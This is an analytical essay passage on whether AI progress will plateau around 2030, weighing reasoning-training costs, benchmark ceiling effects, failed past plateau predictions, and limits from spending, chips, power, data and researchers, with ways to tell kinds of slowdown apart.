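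For one training recipe, this is the compression that the early-plateau argument predicts, but the cause was partly different. OpenAI found out what happens when a company adds far more compute to largely the same method, more than it ran out of ideas. Any shortage of training text would also be a limit on inputs rather than ideas.

Progress did not plateau as predicted. Reasoning models appeared before GPT-4.5, and overall progress was faster after the shift to them than before it. Some of the same investment that funded pretraining had also funded reasoning models. In May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI published research on rewarding correct steps in mathematical reasoning while preparing larger pretraining runs.

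One quick shift, from pretraining to reasoning training, is not much evidence that the next will be quick. Reasoning training was also easy to adopt because it used the same chips, much of the same software, and models that companies had already pretrained. A replacement for the transformer might require changing all three.

Reasoning training is a new paradigm in how models are trained, because the model learns from the success of its own attempts instead of from text that people wrote. It is still an extension of the transformer language model. DeepSeek-R1 would not have existed without the pretrained network it was built on, and better pretraining should give reasoning training a stronger model to start from.

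The shift from pretraining to reasoning models supports the view that investment makes new training recipes replace old ones faster. For language models as a whole, it only shows that in 2024 more improvements were still available than people who looked at pretraining alone supposed. It provides no evidence about how quickly the field could replace language models, because the field hasn't had to.

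### The cost of scaling reasoning training

Reasoning training could also run into diminishing returns, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He distinguishes between using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) during training and using more for inference, the computation a model runs each time it answers a question.

Ord read the rates of improvement from OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on the mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. RL compute would have to rise about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

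He then compares RL with pretraining:

1. Earlier studies suggest that 100 times the pretraining compute, about the step between successive numbered GPT models, is worth roughly the same as 1,000 times the inference.
2. Matching a given increase in inference takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute.
3. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, so RL needs six.

A gain the size of a full GPT generation would therefore take about a million times the RL compute.

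At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning without adding much to total training compute, because RL started from a small base. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), slightly below the 147.5 of OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier.

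Ord's estimate could be too pessimistic for several reasons. His figures come mainly from one company's charts, which show scores on a contest with a ceiling of 100% and don't show how much compute was used. They also describe only one method of reinforcement learning. Better methods or better practice problems could raise the gain from the same compute, as they have in pretraining.

The gains from RL and inference are also hard to separate. A model without reasoning training often gains little from thinking longer, so some of the benefit that Ord attributes to inference depends on that training. He accepts that RL made long reasoning possible, but he is concerned that companies must pay for the extra thinking every time someone uses the model, while they pay for training only once.

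Judging by recent models, this recurring cost can fall quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 20% price cut accounts for only a small part of the saving.

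If Ord is right, progress should have slowed after the middle of 2025, when RL stopped being cheap relative to pretraining, but the ECI shows no slowdown for more than a year after that. According to Mowshowitz, METR's investigation of Anthropic also found no strong diminishing returns. Ord's figures for RL could still be correct if cheaper inference, better pretraining and larger budgets made up the difference. In that case, progress depends more on continued growth in spending than the smooth trend suggests.

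### Tests near their ceiling

Some apparent evidence of a plateau comes from tests on which models score close to the maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares AI spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

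In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. That left at most 13.6 points for all later models combined, so another 16-point gain in a year was impossible, however much models improved. Some of the test's official answers are also wrong or ambiguous, so even a perfect model would probably score below 100%.

A small gain can be a large improvement when a model's score is already high. A model that goes from 90% to 93.6%, for example, makes 36% fewer errors.

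The same thing happens with a standard model of test scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. Suppose C starts equal to D and rises by 1 each year. The score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. We would therefore expect a fall like the one from 16.1 to 3.6 if progress on this kind of test were steady.

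El Louadi's spending figures are also a poor measure of research effort. They come mainly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track money invested in companies, and much of that money never goes to research.

El Louadi presents a second chart as evidence that progress has had no turning point. He calculated the line on it from the growth in training compute, using a scaling law to estimate how far the loss should have fallen, and didn't use test results. Because compute grew steadily, the line would be smooth even if the models' actual progress had plateaued or accelerated.

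In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fits an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The curve flattens near 95%, and Shukla concludes that ten times the compute will soon add only 1 to 2 points.

Shukla fixed the curve using only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took its steepness from an earlier scaling law. Two points aren't enough to determine where an S-curve levels off. He also applies the scaling law's exponent of 0.34 to compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Their law implies an exponent for compute of about 0.15 when a developer enlarges the model and its training data together. Ten times the compute removes 54% of the removable loss with an exponent of 0.34, but only about 30% with 0.15, so Shukla's exponent makes models appear to near the ceiling much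 faster.

Even a correct forecast for MMLU-Pro would be weak evidence about AI in general. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.4 on the ECI, more than 20 points below the record in September 2026. Shukla's criticism is of pure scaling, and he sees the flattening graph as a sign that developers will turn to other methods. He expects progress to continue through routes such as better architectures and more thinking at inference time.

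Newer tests with more room for improvement have shown rapid gains. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The later result uses a corrected set of problems, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable.

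ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Astra's score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The software therefore added about 37 percentage points without any change to the model.

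Test scores overstate progress when a test is new, just as they understate it when a test is old. Researchers usually design a benchmark that current models fail, so scores start near zero and then rise steeply through the middle of the range. Developers may also train specifically for the abilities it measures. The ECI reduces both problems by combining tests of different difficulty, but it still needs new hard tests to distinguish the best models from one another.

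### Earlier claims that AI had plateaued

People have announced a plateau several times since the current boom began. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and GPT-4 came out a year later. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. Over the following year the ECI record rose by more than 10 points. In October 2024 Wadhwa claimed that language models might already have peaked, and the record rose by nearly 14 points over the next year.

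Some of these claims were more wrong than others. Gates was speaking during a slow period, when no model had surpassed GPT-4 for months. Marcus argued that larger models would still be unreliable and that the field would need to add symbolic methods. His point about reliability has held up better than his headline, since AI agents still make errors on short tasks. The reports of late 2024 were about pretraining, and they were probably right that its returns had become less attractive, but it was a mistake to assume that language models would therefore stop improving.

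Past predictions of a plateau have failed, which is a good reason to distrust a new one based on one disappointing model or flattening scores on one test. It is a weaker reason to expect that progress will continue, because predictions made too early fail even if a plateau eventually comes. The record would therefore look much the same shortly before a real plateau as it does now.

Deep learning has kept improving since 2012, but that record alone gives no grounds for dismissing a plateau before 2032. Suppose each year carries the same unknown chance of a plateau, with every value of that chance equally likely at the outset. After 14 years without a plateau, the chance of one is 1 in 16 in the next year and 25% within five years. These assumptions are crude, since the risk surely changes with spending and technology.

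Progress continued after GPT-4.5 because OpenAI already had another training method that was cheap to scale and could use its existing models. AI laboratories may have similar methods in development now, but outsiders can't tell how many. The scores up to November 2026 can't show whether reasoning training is the last large improvement of this kind available to language models.

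## Forecasts of spending, chips, power and data

Projecting the inputs to AI progress is easier than telling from test scores how many improvements remain. AI companies have grown partly by taking larger shares of existing resources, such as advanced chip factories' capacity, big technology firms' cash and the supply of trained researchers. No share can exceed 100%, so this kind of growth has to end. Some forecasters therefore think today's pace comes at the expense of later progress, which they expect to slow around 2030 even if researchers still have plenty of ideas.

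### This decade or bust

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in 2024. In an addendum to "From GPT-4 to AGI", part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive this decade, but may take much longer if it doesn't. He uses AGI to mean AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

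His reason is that the field is making gains it can make only once. A million dollars used to be an outrageous sum to spend on one model, and by 2030 he expects computing clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. Chips have improved unusually quickly because designers specialised them for AI, which they can't do twice. He is least sure about algorithms. He doesn't expect a hard limit, but once most of the available talent works on AI, the research workforce can't keep growing as fast as it has.

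Aschenbrenner thinks people should be uncertain about how much *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AGI needs, rather than directly about the year it arrives. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need any number of further tenfold increases from one to ten. If the field makes five of them in four years and then one every four years, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year is 12.5% for the first four years and 2.5% afterwards. These numbers are invented, but someone who reasons this way can think AGI is fairly likely soon and unlikely in any given year after that.

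Benjamin Todd makes a more gradual version of the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. He estimates that the compute available for training and running AI is tripling every year and can keep doing so until at least 2028, after which bottlenecks become likely. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. AI could prevent this slowdown by generating enough revenue to fund its own expansion, or by doing enough of the research.

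### Why repeating this decade's growth could take until 2050

A calculation that forecasters discussed in 2025 shows how large the slowdown could be. It covers only the raw computing speed of the largest training systems:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is about 160 times the computing speed in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year.
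2. Better chips explain only some of this, because computing speed per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the growth comes from spending. The largest system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026.
3. On the same trend, a system in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and be 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's (3.55^6 ≈ 2,000). One in 2030 would cost about $770 billion, which probably nobody would pay unless AI had become far more valuable.
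4. If spending stays at its 2028 level, only the 1.4-fold improvement remains. Another 2,000-fold increase then takes ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or about 22.6 years, which is around 2050.

Growth in compute would slow from 1.8 doublings a year to about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in training compute adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the yearly gain from compute alone would drop from about 8 points to about 2. This calculation doesn't depend on how many ideas remain. Each doubling would still add as much as before, so the plateau would come from a limit on inputs.

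The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If spending grew 10% a year instead of staying flat, compute would grow about 1.54-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 or 2046. But chips may also improve more slowly, because chipmakers have relied on growing research budgets, which might level off if chip sales did. If that slowed compute growth to 1.2-fold a year, the second increase would take about 42 years.

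Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. 80,000 Hours estimates that they multiply effective compute about threefold a year, which combines with fourfold growth in training compute to make effective compute grow 12-fold. If training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, which is 42% fewer doublings than at the 12-fold rate. If algorithmic progress also fell to 1.5-fold a year, because researchers had less compute for experiments, there would be 70% fewer doublings than at the 12-fold rate.

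Heavy investment brings this kind of plateau forward. If spending on the largest system had grown 1.5-fold a year from 2024, it would have reached $140 billion around 2032 or 2033 instead of 2028. The plateau would have come later, and the field would have had less compute until then.

### Revenue and financing

80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion. That revenue grew threefold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment this year.

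If that spending keeps growing 75% a year, revenue would overtake it in under two years by growing 5.5-fold a year, in nearly four years by tripling each year, and in about fifteen by doubling each year. Breaking even could take more or less time than that, since some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, chips last several years and AI companies have other costs. But the wide range shows how much the financing depends on revenue continuing to grow very fast.

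Revenue can't triple for long either. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion, just under a tenth of today's world economy, in about four years. After two more triplings, it would equal most of the world economy.

The four companies also have little spare cash to close the gap. Raising their spending another 75% in 2027 would cost about $550 billion more than they are spending in 2026, but their combined free cash flow has fallen to about $62 billion. Higher sales, borrowing or outside investors would have to supply nearly all the rest.

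People disagree about whether the returns justify this spending. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI by early 2026, up 54% in a year. Most of the tools they use are free or nearly free, so AI companies collect only a little of that value and can't use the rest to buy chips now, though they may find ways to charge for more of it.

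### Chips and memory

Money alone may not buy enough chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips. AI chip output could therefore grow much faster than total chip output. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so using the rest could at most double their output. After that, TSMC would have to build new factories to make more.

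New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML, at full capacity, might support only a 20% yearly increase in world chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by 56% a year, compared with recent growth of three- to fivefold a year.

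That is close to the 1.54-fold growth in the financial calculation with modest spending growth, even though that calculation starts from budgets and this one from factories. In both, the next 2,000-fold increase takes around 17 or 18 years. Their agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the slowdown depends on one doubtful number, though both assume that chips keep improving.

High revenue could loosen this limit. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, an amount the four large technology companies spend in about eleven weeks at this year's rate. TSMC and ASML could expand faster if customers committed to buying the output, although a commitment signed in 2028 wouldn't lead to many more chips before the early 2030s.

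A memory shortage can delay deliveries of AI chips even if TSMC has spare capacity. AI chips need fast memory stacked close to the processor, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Technology companies were already short of memory chips in 2026.

### Power

80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if AI chip sales stay at their present level. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to at least 40%. The country could build the power stations, but it would need many skilled workers and permits in a short time.

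The price of electricity is less of an obstacle than how quickly companies can get it. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI thinks companies could get this much power by spreading a run over several sites and by using solar panels with batteries, or off-grid gas generators.

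AI companies may find it harder to get permission to build. Constantin notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Spending more can get a company a gas turbine ahead of other customers, but it can't overturn a town's vote against a data centre.

### Construction lead times

Each increase in scale also takes longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025:

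| Main task | A laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

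Investors don't want to commit a thousand times today's spending at once, because they would lose too much if the returns disappointed. They would rather fund a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next increase. If each round takes longer to build, they also wait longer for that evidence.

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Growth from 2025 to 2035 would then average a little over 1.5-fold a year.

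The size of this delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the waits accumulate from one round to the next. Companies can shorten some of these waits. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical.

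### Text and researchers

The supply of text is easier to estimate than the supply of funding. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, and finds that training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Meta used about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. At that growth rate, a model would need 100 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,000 trillion in 2028.

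A standard approximation shows how the need for text depends on compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters a model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. If the best results come from using k tokens per parameter, then:

D = √(k × compute / 6)

So 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. A run of 5 × 10^28 calculations, roughly what the $140 billion system of 2028 could do, would need about 400 trillion tokens if k were 20, the figure associated with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Many current models activate only a small part of their network for each token and do best with more text. If k were 240, the same run would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, more than the highest estimate of what exists.

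Developers can work around this by repeating the same text a few times with little loss, training on images and video, or having models produce new data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice. It is less certain how far model-generated data can replace human text in subjects where a computer can't check the answers.

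A shortage of text is a limit on inputs, but a new idea could remove that limit. For example, a method that learned as efficiently as people do would make the existing text last much longer.

The number of researchers can't keep rising at the recent rate either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. At that pace, it would have 300,000 by around 2033. Not all of them do research, but this projection illustrates why 80,000 Hours expects growth in the workforce to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers.

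### The forecasts against what companies have built

Epoch AI's two analyses seem to conflict. One argued that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, while the other, *AI in 2030*, found that present trends could continue until 2030. If they do, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10^29 calculations, about 1,000 times as many as the largest in 2025.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because lead times affect the total compute a company owns, while the second forecast concerns its largest training run. That run can grow faster than the total if the company devotes a larger share of its chips to it. In 2025 a leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while under way. Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and training runs to grow four- to fivefold.

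These growth rates could last until about 2030 but not much longer. If training runs stayed the same length, the largest one would use 40% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 at fourfold growth, and about 120% at fivefold growth, which is impossible. But capacity has grown faster than expected, at about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the share would be only about 7–20%.

Edelman of Epoch AI said in a podcast with her colleague Sevilla that she expects growth in training compute to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold, because companies don't want training runs to last more than a few months. Companies that wait can start with better chips and algorithms, and a very long run delays the product. She still expects a run of 10^29 calculations by 2030. Five years of growth at her lower rates would increase compute only 100- to 240-fold, so companies would have to find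 a further four- to tenfold increase elsewhere, for example by using whole clusters where they now use parts.

Construction so far supports the view that trends will continue. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI started from. The largest site draws about one gigawatt. If the largest training runs start at that size and their power demand grows 2.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, they will reach 10 gigawatts around the end of 2029.

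Data center construction also shows signs of delay. The developer Crusoe aimed to expand the Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, but no site on Epoch AI's November ranking had reached that size. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, isn't due until late 2029 or 2030.

This year's construction is weak evidence about what happens after 2028. Companies ordered much of the capacity that opened in 2026 one to three years earlier, so it mostly reflects how confident they were then. The orders they place in 2027 will be better evidence of whether growth in compute slows at the end of the decade.

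### What forecasters and experts expect

Bengio and colleagues consider outcomes from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible, a range too wide to be much help in planning. 80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40% that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% that it does so later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of something closer to normal. Todd warns that these odds can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

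Toby Ord, whose estimates of the cost of reinforcement learning appear above, expects noticeable slowing from 2027. This is plausible partly because reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so companies can no longer scale it up cheaply.

The AI100 panel's warning about scaling came from 12 experts chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Stanford HAI, which also runs AI100, says in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) that AI capability is not plateauing. Both can be right, because the panel's warning covers only scaling, which is one way to make progress.

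The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question wasn't about whether current methods will plateau, though people often cite the result as a prediction that they will. Someone could expect current methods to improve rapidly for ten years and still fall short of AGI, or expect AGI soon from a new method.

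Forecasters have a poor record on AI's abilities, and their best-known errors have been underestimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either specialists or "superforecasters", people who had done well on earlier questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median specialist gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts are worth considering, though this record gives little reason for confidence in them.

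People who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026.

These errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't be able to do something by a given date. They give less reason to doubt estimates of the limits on inputs, because a forecaster can underestimate what a model will do with a given amount of compute and still be right about how many lithography machines ASML can make. Forecasts of inputs have also been too low recently, with revenue and compute both growing faster than Epoch AI projected, but faster growth also reaches those limits sooner.

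### Telling one kind of slowdown from another

If progress slows around 2030, people will disagree about the reason. The main candidates would leave different traces:

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Chips, memory or power run short | Prices rise, orders wait longer, and each doubling of effort still adds as much as before |
| Finance runs short | Orders fall, chip prices drop, some machines stand idle, and each doubling of effort still adds as much as before |
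| Ideas run out | Effort keeps growing, but each doubling adds less, even on small and cheap models |
| Companies hold back for safety | The slowdown follows an announcement, and internal models may pull further ahead of released ones |
| Governments restrict development | The slowdown begins with a law or a refused permit, and progress continues where the rule doesn't apply |

Small experiments are especially useful for detecting when ideas are running out, because shortages hardly affect them. Anyone with eight chips can enter the NanoGPT speedrun. If the work needed for each 1% improvement in the speedrun rose fivefold while the tools kept getting better, a power shortage couldn't be the reason. If the work did not rise, the result would be less informative, since ideas could run out for the largest models while small ones still had room to improve.

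Slowdowns that companies choose should be easier to date, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were, but they can still hide another cause. A company whose next model is disappointing may prefer to say that it is being careful, and outsiders would need its test results to check.

The hardest case to identify is one in which researchers run out of ideas first and investors then cut their spending. 80,000 Hours describes a version of this in which AI masters tasks with answers that a computer can check but stays poor at long, ill-defined work. Once it has automated the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing, free models catch up and investors cut back. On a chart of spending and test scores, this could look like a financial limit, although investors cut back because the method had stopped improving at the long, ill-defined work.

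The order of events would help show whether the method or its funding failed first. It was probably the method if each doubling of effort began to add less while spending was still rising, and probably the funding if spending fell while each doubling still added as much as before. Long construction times make this easier to see, because data centres already on order keep opening for a year or more after investors lose confidence. Compute would still be growing during that period, so a sharp fall in progress would be hard to blame on a compute shortage.
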